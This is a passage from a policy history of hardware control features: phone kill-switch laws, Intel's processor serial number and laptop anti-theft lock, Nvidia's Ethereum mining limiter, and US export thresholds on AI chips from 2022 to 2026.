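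The Chinese government also used its own purchasing to promote the standard, as the Clinton administration had done for Clipper. In December 2005 three ministries told public bodies to give priority to Chinese wireless technology. The policy avoided a WTO dispute because China had made no WTO commitments on government procurement, but it seems to have had little effect on the wider market.

China had more success with phones, which need government certification before they can go on sale. After the 2004 postponement, the authorities stopped certifying any phones with Wi-Fi. In 2009 they began certifying them if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first official iPhone for China, released that year, had no Wi-Fi. By May 2010 regulators had cleared the radio frequencies for a new Apple phone with both Wi-Fi and WAPI, and Apple later sold such phones in China.

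Broadcom changed its position too. In November 2009, less than six years after its chief executive had threatened to stay out of China, Broadcom (2009) announced that many of its chips supported WAPI and said it was "pleased to support" the standard. Compliance had become much easier because Broadcom could combine WAPI software with its existing chips and no longer had to obtain a secret cipher from a competitor. It also expected large sales of smartphones in China. Few people there seem to have used WAPI, probably because the devices could also connect through ordinary Wi-Fi.

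## Laws requiring a shut-off function in phones, 2013–2015

In 2014, Minnesota and California passed laws requiring phones sold there to have protection against theft. California's law was stricter and required new smartphones to have a remote shut-off. The wireless industry had warned that hackers would use such a kill switch to disable people's phones. A month before Minnesota passed its law, the industry promised to provide one voluntarily. By then Apple had built a version into the iPhone, and the chip maker Qualcomm soon advertised its own. Thefts fell in several cities, but much of the decline came before the laws applied to any phone.

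### The prosecutors' campaign

In June 2013 Eric Schneiderman, the New York attorney general, and George Gascón, the San Francisco district attorney, met representatives of Apple, Google, Samsung and Microsoft. They also launched Secure Our Smartphones, a coalition of prosecutors, police chiefs and consumer advocates. In their press release, reproduced in Hawai'i Free Press' *Hawaii AG Joins 'Secure Our Smartphones' Initiative* (2013), they called for phones to come standard with a kill switch that would permanently disable them if stolen, or with something equally effective. If stolen phones did not work, nobody would buy them and thieves would have no reason to take them.

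No state yet required such a feature, so the coalition relied on publicity and investors. New York's comptroller, who oversees the state pension fund, asked the four companies' chief executives what they were doing to protect their brands. The coalition also said it would study how the economics of theft had affected the industry's decisions, implying that companies might be profiting from replacing stolen phones.

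Phone theft was a serious problem, but some of the campaign's numbers were poor. Schneiderman said that about 113 smartphones were lost or stolen every minute in the United States. That is 59 million a year, about 21 times the 2.8 million that Consumer Reports estimated for 2012 (1.6 million stolen and 1.2 million lost). *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research*, in Tom's Guide, added that thefts may have risen because more people had smartphones to steal. The share of American adults who owned a smartphone grew from 33 per cent in 2011 to 45 per cent in 2012.

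In November, attorneys general from 31 states and territories wrote to Google, Motorola, Microsoft and Samsung (State Attorneys General, 2013). They called some new security features encouraging but warned that these might not be very effective if owners could opt out or had to pay for them. They also said they understood that South Korea had already made a kill switch compulsory, and asked what this implied about the manufacturers' abilities.

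### Why the carriers objected

Samsung proposed to preload its phones with LoJack, anti-theft software that some customers already paid for by subscription. According to International Business Times' *Wireless Carriers Reject Samsung’s Anti-Theft ‘Kill Switch’ For Smartphones*, Gascón said that the carriers AT&T, Verizon, Sprint, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular were resisting the plan. He suspected that they wanted to protect their sales of phone insurance. RCR Wireless reported that the carriers denied this and said they feared hackers would take control of the software.

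The evidence for Gascón's suspicion is circumstantial. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, calculated in 2014 that kill switches could eventually save American consumers $3.4 billion. According to Consumer Reports (2015), that total included part of what consumers spent on phone insurance. If he was right, the carriers stood to lose some revenue, but that does not show that they blocked Samsung to protect it.

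CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, argued against a shut-off function on security grounds in an FCC filing titled "Why a 'Kill Switch' isn't the answer". As Computerworld summarised the argument, a carrier would disable a phone by sending it a message, such as a special text. Every carrier would have to know the message's format, so the format could not stay secret. Anyone who learned it could permanently disable phones, including those of soldiers and police officers.

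This was a fair objection to the design CTIA described, in which one kind of command works on every phone and nobody can undo it. The prosecutors had prompted the objection by asking for a way to disable phones permanently. It was weaker against a lock that the owner could reverse and that depended on each owner's password.

The industry's alternative was a shared blacklist. Each handset has a 15-digit identity number, and in November 2013 American carriers completed a database that let them refuse service to any phone reported stolen. The criminologist Farrell (2015) explained in *Preventing phone theft and robbery* that such lists had not ended theft elsewhere because thieves could reprogram many phones with a new number or sell them abroad. As of 2012, only eight countries had all their networks connected to the international database.

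### Activation Lock and the industry's promise

Before 2013 a thief could erase a phone, restore its factory settings and sell it as a working device. Apple's Activation Lock, released in September of that year, was designed to stop this:

1. The owner enrols the phone in Find My iPhone, a free service tied to the owner's Apple account.
2. If the phone goes missing, the owner logs in from another device to locate, lock or erase it.
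3. Anyone who erases the phone has to enter the owner's username and password before it will work again.
4. An owner who recovers the phone can enter them and go on using it.

The lock does not need a universal kill message, so CTIA's main objection did not apply to it. At first, owners had to switch it on. In September 2014 Apple turned it on by default and let owners opt out, according to eWeek. No American law required Apple to offer the lock or turn it on by default, but the coalition had been pressuring the company, and its technical experts tested the lock in July 2013.

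The rest of the industry followed on 15 April 2014, when CTIA (2014) announced a "voluntary commitment". Phone makers and operating system companies promised that models first manufactured after July 2015 would offer a free tool to erase the owner's data, lock the phone, prevent reactivation without the owner's permission, and reverse the lock if the owner got the phone back. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung signed. The five carriers that Gascón had accused of resisting also signed, and promised to let the tools work on their networks.

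CTIA had only partly changed its position. Its president, Steve Largent, still warned that hackers could exploit a "trap door" if every phone used the same technology, and the promise let each company design its own. The timing suggests that politics also mattered. In the same announcement, a Minnesota legislator said his state might pass the first kill switch law the following week.

The promise satisfied some politicians. An Illinois state senator said the state had got the solution it wanted. A Chicago alderman sponsoring a city mandate praised the companies but said he would watch whether they kept their word. Associations Now (2014) reported that others complained that customers would have to opt in. The companies could offer the tool as a download, so many phones might never have it, and a thief would have little reason to assume that any particular phone was locked.

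### What the two states required

Minnesota's governor signed its law on 14 May 2014, and California's followed in August. They had similar start dates but asked for quite different things:

| | Industry promise | Minnesota | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones covered | New models first made after July 2015 | New smartphones made from 1 July 2015 | Smartphones made from 1 July 2015, except some older models |
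| Function | Erase, lock, prevent reactivation, reverse | "Antitheft functionality", not defined | Reversible shut-off of calls, texts and internet that survives a factory reset |
| On the phone at sale | Optional, since the owner could download it | Optional, since the owner could download it | Compulsory |
| Who can reactivate the phone | The authorised user | Not specified | The authorised user |
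| Opting out | Not specified | Not specified | At any time, by the authorised user |
| Fine for selling a phone without it | None | None specified | $500 to $2,500 per phone |

The phone provision in the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 241--S.F.No. 1740* required little more than the industry had promised a month earlier. MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014) quoted a writer at The Verge who noticed that the text did not require a kill switch. The act was much stricter with dealers in used phones, who had to record each seller's identity document, pay by cheque or electronic transfer, and film the seller's face. The phone provision was still in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2025* (2025).

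Senator Mark Leno introduced the California bill in February 2014. It failed its first vote but passed on a later attempt. A May amendment, shown in the California Legislature's *SB 962* (2014), moved the start date from January to July 2015, which matched the industry's own timetable.

Fortune (2014) reported that California required the shut-off function to be on by default. The law in the California Legislature's *2017 California Code* (2017) is milder, requiring a phone to prompt its owner during setup to choose whether to enable the function and letting the owner refuse or turn it off later. Only the owner, or someone the owner has chosen, may do this, which should prevent a thief from disabling it.

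The law did not specify who could send the shut-off command, but it made any government request to cut off someone's service that way subject to an existing section of the state's utilities code. Legislators also took account of some of the industry's worries. Emergency calls had to keep working. If hackers defeated a phone's lock, the retailer was liable only if it had sold the phone after learning that the flaw could not be fixed. Cities and counties could not add their own requirements, which spared vendors local rules like the one under discussion in Chicago.

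The fines applied only to shops in California, but the function became common well beyond the state. An Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?* described kill switches as standard on iPhones and Android phones since 2015. California's law was at most part of the reason, since Apple had acted first and the industry's promise covered the whole country. In 2015 FCC advisers recommended that the locks be on by default, and wireless companies then promised to make their tools easier to use and more widely adopted, according to Broadcasting & Cable's *Wireless Companies Update Anti-Theft Tools*.

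### Qualcomm's switch in the chip

Minnesota also required the industry to explain how its tools worked. Seventeen companies, including Apple, Google, Samsung and the main carriers, submitted a *Joint Report on Smartphone Antitheft Functionality*. It shows that vendors generally gave the controls to the owner, though the details differed:

| Tool | What locks the phone | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
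| Apple's Activation Lock | An erase or reset of an enrolled phone | The owner's Apple account name and password |
| Samsung's Reactivation Lock | A factory reset, if the owner has turned the lock on | The owner's Samsung account name and password |
| BlackBerry Protect | The owner's report of a theft, or ten wrong passwords | The owner's BlackBerry credentials, or a tool for authorised service staff |
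| Qualcomm's SafeSwitch | A command from the owner through a website | Credentials with a key that the website issues for that session |

Owners still had to trust the companies that ran the accounts and websites. BlackBerry also gave service staff a way to unlock phones, and an organisation that used Google's business accounts could erase an employee's phone remotely.

SafeSwitch is the closest of these tools to a shut-off in a chip. Most of the others were part of the phone's software, which a thief might try to replace. Qualcomm (2014), which designs the main processors for many phones, announced SafeSwitch that September and cited California's legislation as one reason for public interest in phone security. A marketing manager explained in Qualcomm's *Snapdragon processors address mobile security with smartphone kill switch* (2015) that SafeSwitch started early in the boot process, before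 the operating system loaded. It was designed to detect attempts to wipe the phone or install malicious software, and to resist replacement of the chip.

SafeSwitch also addressed CTIA's fear of hackers by having the hardware verify each command. Qualcomm said this would make it "less feasible" to maliciously lock someone else's phone or to unlock a stolen one. These are a vendor's claims about its own product.

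Neither state had required a shut-off in the processor, but Qualcomm offered one, first in the Snapdragon 810, its flagship phone chip. It advertised the feature as "a superior kill switch solution", much as Intel had earlier sold a shut-off for laptops. Phone makers and carriers decided whether to make Qualcomm's shut-off available to customers.

### Did thefts fall?

The campaign published its best-known results in February 2015. Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015), a Reuters story, gave figures for San Francisco and New York, and iClarified's *Activation Lock Decreases iPhone Theft by 25% in New York* added London. Police data that the *Wall Street Journal* collected from other cities, as reported in 9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, were less impressive:

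| City | Change in thefts after Activation Lock |
|---|---|
| London | −50% |
| San Francisco | −40% |
| New York | −25% |
| Austin | −17% |
| Oakland | −11% |
| Seattle | +32% |

The London figure may cover all smartphones, while the others cover iPhones, and the cities did not all measure the same period. Officials from the three cities with the largest declines had led the campaign, so the first announcement gave too favourable a picture. RCR Wireless' *Does the kill switch work?* found that almost two years after the lock's release, iPhone thefts were well down in San Francisco and Oakland but back to about their September 2013 level in Austin and Seattle. It suggested that thieves could still sell disabled phones for parts and that they knew many owners had not activated the lock.

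Some of the American decline may be due to the blacklist, which carriers completed only two months after Apple released the lock. But a new blacklist cannot explain the fall in London, because British networks had been blacklisting stolen phones for years.

Comparing iPhones with phones that had no lock would help separate the two. The coalition made this comparison in a June 2014 report, which Virtanen covered in *Crime data show iPhone ‘kill switch’ cuts thefts*. It found that thefts and robberies of iPhones had dropped sharply while crimes against people carrying other phones had surged. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don’t prefer Samsung to Apple*, disputed that Samsung phones had become the preferred target in New York. A fair comparison would have to account for how many of each phone people owned. Even if the coalition was right, some thieves may have switched to other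 phones, in which case the lock protected iPhone owners partly by shifting crime onto other people. However, WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) reported that robberies of all mobile phones in New York had fallen by 16 per cent since September 2013, so thieves had not switched completely.

National estimates of smartphone thefts also fell before the laws could have had much effect. PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* put thefts at 3.1 million in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a drop of about a third. Both state laws applied only to phones made from July 2015, so the legal requirement itself cannot account for the drop, though the companies may have acted earlier because they expected legislation. Universal adoption of the locks cannot account for it either, because Consumer Reports still predicted in 2015 that it would be a long time before all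 Android models had one.

Gascón nevertheless credited California's law. In 2017 his office released police figures showing that San Francisco robberies involving smartphones had fallen by 50 per cent since 2013, and by 22 per cent between 2015 and 2016, according to MacSurfer. By these figures, robberies were already about 36 per cent below their 2013 level in 2015, when the law had covered new phones for at most six months. The law may have contributed to the later decline, but other changes in the city may have too.

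No controlled study of the locks or the laws seems to exist. Farrell, who reviewed the research on phone theft just before the laws took effect, thought kill switches had potential but might run into the same problems as blacklists. Thieves might find ways to reprogram a phone that its owner could reactivate. Making the function reversible was safer for customers but could therefore make it less effective against thieves. Farrell found one sign that Apple's lock was affecting the resale market. A Canadian company that bought used phones by post would pay for an Apple device only if the seller had disabled Find My iPhone. But people were still selling locked phones on eBay.

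Putting this together, Activation Lock probably reduced iPhone theft in some cities. The additional effect of the laws is unknown.

### Whose interests the lock served

The theft figures can't show whether CTIA's predictions of abuse came true, because police were counting stolen phones, not phones locked by hackers or by mistake. The designs did remove the particular danger CTIA had described, because an attacker who stole one person's password might be able to lock that person's phone but not everyone else's. An attack on a company's account system could affect far more people, and making the lock reversible would limit the damage but not prevent the attack.

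The main difference between a phone lock and a shut-off in an AI chip is that the phone's owner wants the lock to work. It shuts out thieves and the owner can normally control it, so Apple and Qualcomm could present it as a benefit to customers, and California could let owners opt out without defeating the law's purpose. If a smuggler diverts an AI chip, its user may be the person the government wants to stop, and that user would turn off an optional lock. Someone other than the user would therefore have to control a shut-off meant to enforce export controls, which is one reason Nvidia rejects the comparison with phones. A legitimate buyer would also have to trust whoever held the controls, and could not undo a mistaken shut-off by entering a password.

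## Serial numbers, shut-offs and speed limits that chip makers built themselves

Chip makers have built shut-offs and similar functions voluntarily, in addition to the phone shut-off that California required. In 1999 Intel gave every Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read, then left it out of its next design after privacy groups organized a boycott. Intel later sold a function that disabled stolen laptops, and ended the service in 2015. In 2021 Nvidia halved the speed at which some of its graphics cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and miners took about a year to defeat the limit completely. These products are a partial test of vendors' claims that comparable functions on AI chips are infeasible or dangerous.

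### The Pentium III serial number

Intel announced the serial number in January 1999, a month before the Pentium III went on sale. It expected company IT departments to use the number to track their computers. Websites could use it alongside a password to check that a customer was on their usual PC. In a technical note for programmers, Intel (1999) also suggested using it to control access to files and protect backups.

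The number was 96 bits long. The first 32 bits gave the processor's type, family, model and revision, and the other 64 distinguished chips of the same version. Programs read the number by running CPUID, an existing instruction that also reported an Intel processor's features. Software could switch the number off until the processor reset, normally when the computer restarted. Intel warned programmers not to assume that the number was unique, because a chip running outside its specified limits might report a wrong or duplicate one.

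A website could read the chip's serial number only by sending software to the customer's PC, which made the number weak proof of identity. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared the number to an identity card, which works only if the merchant can check that the card is not a forgery. A website could not inspect the chip and had to trust what software on the customer's computer reported. Gladman (1999), in *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written for a British civil liberties group, therefore doubted that the number would improve security much until PCs and their software became more secure.

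### The boycott and the complaint

Intel first planned to leave the serial number readable by default. Users could turn it off, but it would come back on whenever the computer restarted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel to Let Users Permanently Disable Tracking*. In late January the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Junkbusters, a lobby group, launched a boycott with a "Big Brother Inside" parody of the "Intel Inside" logo. Hours later, Intel promised software that would keep the number off unless the user turned it on, which did not require redesigning the chip.

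The groups continued the boycott. David Banisar, a lawyer at the privacy centre, objected that websites could turn away anyone who did not reveal the serial number, so a voluntary feature could become compulsory in practice. In *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999), the civil liberties group ACLU told Intel's chief executive that the number threatened anonymity on the web "whether the default is on or off".

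They also doubted that Intel could deliver the new default, because PC makers decided how each computer was configured when it shipped. CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that in February Junkbusters accused Intel of "sleight of hand" over this. Intel answered that every buyer would get the control software on the hard drive, on a CD or directly from Intel.

Gladman found a more basic weakness: any installed program that ran before Intel's control software could read the number, even if the owner had chosen to turn it off. This was possible because Intel recommended that the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC, leave the number readable until the control software turned it off as Windows was starting. A setting in the BIOS would protect owners better, but PC makers did not have to offer one, and few owners would have known how to change it. By March, Intel was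 telling PC makers that most of them had added such a setting and that some planned to ship home computers with the number off.

That advice comes from a confidential briefing, which The Register's *Intel Processor Serial Number Q&A for OEMs* (2000) published a year later. Intel was receiving a hundred or more queries a day about privacy, compared with thousands a day in 1994, when it had sold flawed Pentium chips. The comparison suited Intel, but it suggests that the objections came mostly from organised groups rather than ordinary buyers.

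In late February the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. They asked it to halt shipments of the Pentium III, according to Tech Monitor. Intel pointed out in its briefing that only the FTC could bring a case. The agency asked for clarification, and in April the Center, Consumer Action and the Gay and Lesbian Alliance Against Defamation filed more material, arguing that stalkers and harassers could use the chip's serial number to track people. An FTC spokeswoman told Computerworld New Zealand that the agency does not disclose its response to a complaint unless it acts (*Pentium III serial number protest gains*). It does not appear to have acted against Intel.

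Intel then had to explain why some older Pentium II chips it had sold also had a working serial number, which it had never advertised. A spokesman said Intel had used the circuit to test its manufacturing process and had meant to switch it off before shipping, The Independent's *Network* reported.

### Why Intel dropped the number

In spring 2000 Intel decided to leave the serial number out of Willamette, the design it sold as the Pentium 4. An unnamed Intel source quoted in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) said the gains "were not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". The source said marketing, engineering and privacy staff had told a management committee they opposed the idea. Intel also left out hardware support for digital certificates, a feature banks would have liked.

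Intel confirmed the removal in May but denied that privacy groups had forced it. A spokesman told The Register that newer technologies were better suited to the job (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000). The Register noted that the alternatives an Intel insider listed, such as smart cards and digital signatures, had all existed before the Pentium III. Another spokesman conceded "an element of negativity" around serial numbers. Microsoft said it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

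The official account and the unnamed source's account could both be true. So little software used the number that Intel had almost nothing to lose by dropping it, and even modest bad publicity would have been reason enough. The boycott therefore shows that customers can turn against an identifier they have no use for, though they might tolerate one they need.

### A laptop that could disable itself

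Intel's next function of this kind went to people who had asked for it. Intel Anti-Theft Technology was part of the chipset, the group of chips that connects a laptop's processor to its other parts. A 2011 brief from Intel explains how it worked:

1. The customer bought a laptop with a suitable chipset and firmware, subscribed to a service and activated the function.
2. The laptop checked in with a server from time to time.
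3. If the laptop went missing, the customer reported it and the service sent a "poison pill", a command to lock it. The laptop could also lock itself if it missed its check-ins, if a local timer ran out, or if it detected repeated wrong passwords or the removal of its hard disk.
4. A locked laptop displayed only the owner's contact details. It also hid a piece of data needed to open the encrypted disk, so even the correct password no longer worked.
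5. An owner who recovered the laptop could unlock it with a reactivation code.

The lock worked below the operating system, like Qualcomm's later SafeSwitch for phones. According to an Intel product manual, the lock would still work if a thief reinstalled the operating system, replaced the disk or kept the laptop offline.

The check-ins made this close to an operating licence, because a laptop that lost contact for too long would stop working. A thief could not avoid the lock simply by staying offline, but an honest customer could lose contact too. Some subscribers complained that their own laptops had locked them out. One said his had shut down 21 days after he replaced the disk and installed a new version of Windows. The default limit for going without contact was also 21 days. There seems to be no count of how often such lockouts happened.

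Intel marketed the technology mainly to companies with confidential data on their laptops. It suggested that they could also lock out dismissed staff, so the person using the laptop did not always control the lock. According to Tom's Hardware, consumers could subscribe through Intel, McAfee, Symantec or Absolute Software, which sold the service under the LoJack name. McAfee's *Intel® Anti-Theft Service Help* describes a web page where subscribers could mark a laptop as stolen, track its location and lock it. Intel does not appear to have published subscriber numbers.

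Intel ended its Anti-Theft service on 31 March 2015 and support for it on 31 December, according to its support page *Error Message*, which gives no reason. *Support for Intel AntiTheft (Intel AT) will be deprecated*, by the encryption company WinMagic, puts the cancellation in April 2014, which may refer to Intel's announcement or to the version that other companies built into their security software. Weak demand is a plausible reason. Intel had already withdrawn a one-year activation card in February 2013 (Intel, 2013), and a September notice discontinued activation cards more generally. In December 2014 Norton, Symantec's consumer brand, stopped selling its own anti-theft product as part of a "portfolio simplification process". But companies also drop products that sell adequately, and none of these notices mentions sales.

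Intel was still maintaining the support page in September 2023. On it, Intel tells people whose laptops show the lock screen that all subscriptions have expired, and refers them to McAfee or the manufacturer. Some laptops therefore seem to have stayed locked, or locked themselves, after Intel closed the service that controlled them. A renewable licence for AI chips would raise the same problem, since someone would have to run the servers for as long as customers used the chips.

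### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, people could earn ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, by mining, which meant having computers race to solve mathematical puzzles. Graphics cards were very good at this, so miners bought them in bulk, which worsened a shortage for people who wanted to play games.

In February 2021 Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that its forthcoming RTX 3060 card would mine ether at about half its normal speed. The card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate it, slowed the card when it detected signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, but games ran at full speed. The limit applied only to Ethereum and currencies with similar algorithms, according to ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already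 sold'* reported that Nvidia said it was not limiting cards it had already sold.

Nvidia said it wanted the cards to reach gamers. It also had something to sell to miners. In the same announcement it introduced a separate line of mining processors called CMP, as bit-tech's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate halved in launch driver* (2021) noted. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared the two lines by hash rate, the number of attempts at a puzzle per second:

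| Product | Hash rate (million a second) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, gaming | 121 | 290 |
| RTX 3080, gaming | 98 | 224 |
| CMP 90HX, mining | 86 | 320 |
| RTX 3070, gaming | 62 | 117 |
| CMP 50HX, mining | 45 | 250 |

The RTX 3080 did about 60 per cent more mining per watt than the fastest mining processor. AnandTech thought the 90HX would make financial sense only if it cost around $600. Few miners would choose a CMP processor if they could get an unrestricted gaming card, so Nvidia had a commercial reason to restrict those cards. Its concern for gamers could still have been sincere, since it wanted to keep them as customers.

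In March, soon after the limit was introduced, TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported an apparent bypass, but it probably involved a different cryptocurrency, which Nvidia had not tried to restrict. In mid-March, Nvidia itself released a developer driver that removed the limit in some configurations. It told The Verge that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development", according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*.

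Nvidia could stop distributing the driver but could not recall the copies people had downloaded, so it changed the cards. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* reported that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May had an updated limiter and required a newer driver, and that manufacturers such as Gigabyte sold them as a new revision. Nvidia also added the limiter to new versions of other cards in the series, under the label "Lite Hash Rate".

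By August 2021 miners had software that restored mining to about 70 per cent of full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and Nvidia issued a driver without the limiter in October. The improved limiter had lasted about three months before it was partly bypassed and about a year before it was fully bypassed. Even though it was temporary, it may have led some miners to buy something else.

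### Comparison with a government control on AI chips

The products differed most in who controlled them and who wanted to defeat them:

| | Serial number | Anti-Theft Technology | Lite Hash Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled it | The PC's owner, imperfectly | The subscriber, often an employer | Nvidia |
| The customer's choice | Turn it off | Subscribe or not | Buy a different card |
| Who wanted to defeat it | Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous or fake an identity | Thieves | Miners |
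| What ended it | Bad publicity and little use | Unknown | Ethereum abandoned mining, after a full bypass |

Between them, Intel and Nvidia sold mass-market products with readable chip identities, hardware that could disable a computer and limits that slowed one kind of work, so a vendor can hardly claim that such functions are impossible. It is much harder to make them withstand an owner who has the device and wants to defeat them. Miners are the closest match for chip smugglers, because removing the mining limit made their cards more profitable. Only one group had to find a complete bypass, and everyone else could then download it. Laptop thieves had less to gain from defeating a shut-off, because they could steal a different laptop.

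Nvidia had chosen the limit itself and stood to profit from it, yet it still released a faulty driver that removed the limit. A government that relied on a vendor's software to enforce a compute cap would risk the same sort of mistake, and the vendor might have less reason to prevent it if the cap reduced its sales.

Gladman argued that the serial number's benefits and risks mattered less than who got to decide whether to accept them. The laptop shut-off supports this view, because customers paid for it even though it went much further than the serial number that privacy groups boycotted. The mining limit fits less well, because Nvidia imposed it and people kept buying the cards, although most gamers lost nothing by it and hoped to gain from it. The limit would not have met Nvidia's later condition that such software be optional and under the customer's control. But it gave no outsider access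 to a customer's card, so it does not contradict Nvidia's security argument against kill switches.

None of these products gave a government control over a chip. Their customers had to trust only Intel, Nvidia or an employer, whereas a foreign data centre would also have to trust the US government. There is also no sign that anyone with a state's money and laboratories attacked these products, as a state might attack a control on AI chips. And the vendors could drop a feature when it was no longer worth the trouble. Gladman noted in 1999 that serial numbers could help trace stolen processors, much as governments now want to trace diverted AI chips, but Intel did not seem to be pursuing the idea.

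## Export limits on AI chips, 2022–2026

Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on its chips voluntarily, but from October 2022 the US government limited which AI chips Nvidia and its competitors could sell to China. Nvidia responded three times by designing a slower chip for Chinese customers. The government stopped sales of the third in 2025. Nvidia then concentrated on getting the limit changed, and in January 2026 it won permission to sell a chip nearly seven times as fast as the third. It gained little, because the Chinese government held up most deliveries and Nvidia ended the sales that November. By early December 2026, Congress was close to banning sales of more advanced chips.

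### The threshold of 2022

BIS already controlled fast computers, but the measure that had replaced MTOPS in 2006 counted only arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. AI models mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. On 7 October 2022 BIS announced a separate threshold for individual chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a vendor needed a licence to send China a chip that met both of these conditions:

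- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.
- Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on, came to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations puts different kinds of chip on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS used the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. The data rate mattered because training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle.

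Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, narrowly met the threshold, with a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992. BIS would normally refuse applications to sell such chips to China.

The rule also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Those controls took effect immediately, two weeks before the ones on chips. BIS promised to consider license applications case by case for machines going to factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries, so toolmakers could hope to keep some customers there.

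Vendors and other commenters complained about the speed and complexity of the rule. One said that only a small group of experts could fully understand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it had consulted its technical advisory committees and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. That worry was reasonable, but avoiding the delay meant that BIS set the threshold before most of the industry could point out its weaknesses.

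### Three chips for China

The main weakness was that a chip had to meet both conditions. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower data rate and the same computing speed. In 2023 it did the same to its next chip, the H100, and called the result the H800. The scores below follow from Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | Speed × bit length | Data rate (gigabytes a second) | What Nvidia cut for China |
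|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Nothing (original) |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Data rate, by a third |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Nothing (original) |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Data rate, by more than half |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Computing speed, by 85 per cent |

The A800 and H800 complied with the rule but still gave Chinese developers most of the capability BIS had meant to deny them. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers wrote software to make up for the slower connections between chips.

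BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the data rate from the test. It kept the other part and called it total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by their bit length, added up over all its processing units. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS disregards it.) An H20 can perform 148 trillion, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

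A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence regardless of its data rate. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a vendor could have sold several small chips, each under the threshold, to do the work of one large one. Data-centre chips below 4,800 TPP still needed BIS's clearance if they had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

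The H20 fell just under these limits. Its TPP was 32 points below 2,400, and its density was roughly 2.9, on a chip of about 814 square millimetres. Nvidia almost certainly chose those figures deliberately. Chip companies also had a better idea than in 2022 of where the limits would fall, because BIS had discussed them extensively with its advisory committees.

In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, publicly warned vendors that if they redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, she would control it the next day. She did not control the H20, which Nvidia sold in China throughout 2024. BIS may have thought a chip with 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed posed little danger. But the H20 could read its memory faster than an H100, and memory speed often matters more than computing speed for running a finished model than for training a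 new one. TPP did not measure memory, a fault it shared with MTOPS.

BIS also tried to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. It extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to several dozen more destinations. It would normally approve sales to most of them, but in all of them it would normally refuse a sale if the buyer's parent company was headquartered in China.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

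The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's last major chip control, capped the computing power that most countries could buy. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained shut out. Every other country had a quota of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without using any of the quota. Data-centre companies that met security standards could apply for larger allowances of their own. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country from the middle group.

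A quota on the total computing power a country could buy was harder to design around than a limit on each chip. A vendor could sell slower chips that each used less of the quota, but the total would stay the same.

Nvidia objected that officials had drafted the rule in secret, that it would put ordinary data-centre computing under government control, and that it would drive foreign buyers to other suppliers. SIA complained that the administration was rushing out such a large change days before a new president took office, without meaningful advice from the industry. Some governments also had reason to object, including those of Poland, a NATO member, and Switzerland, because the rule placed their countries in the middle group.

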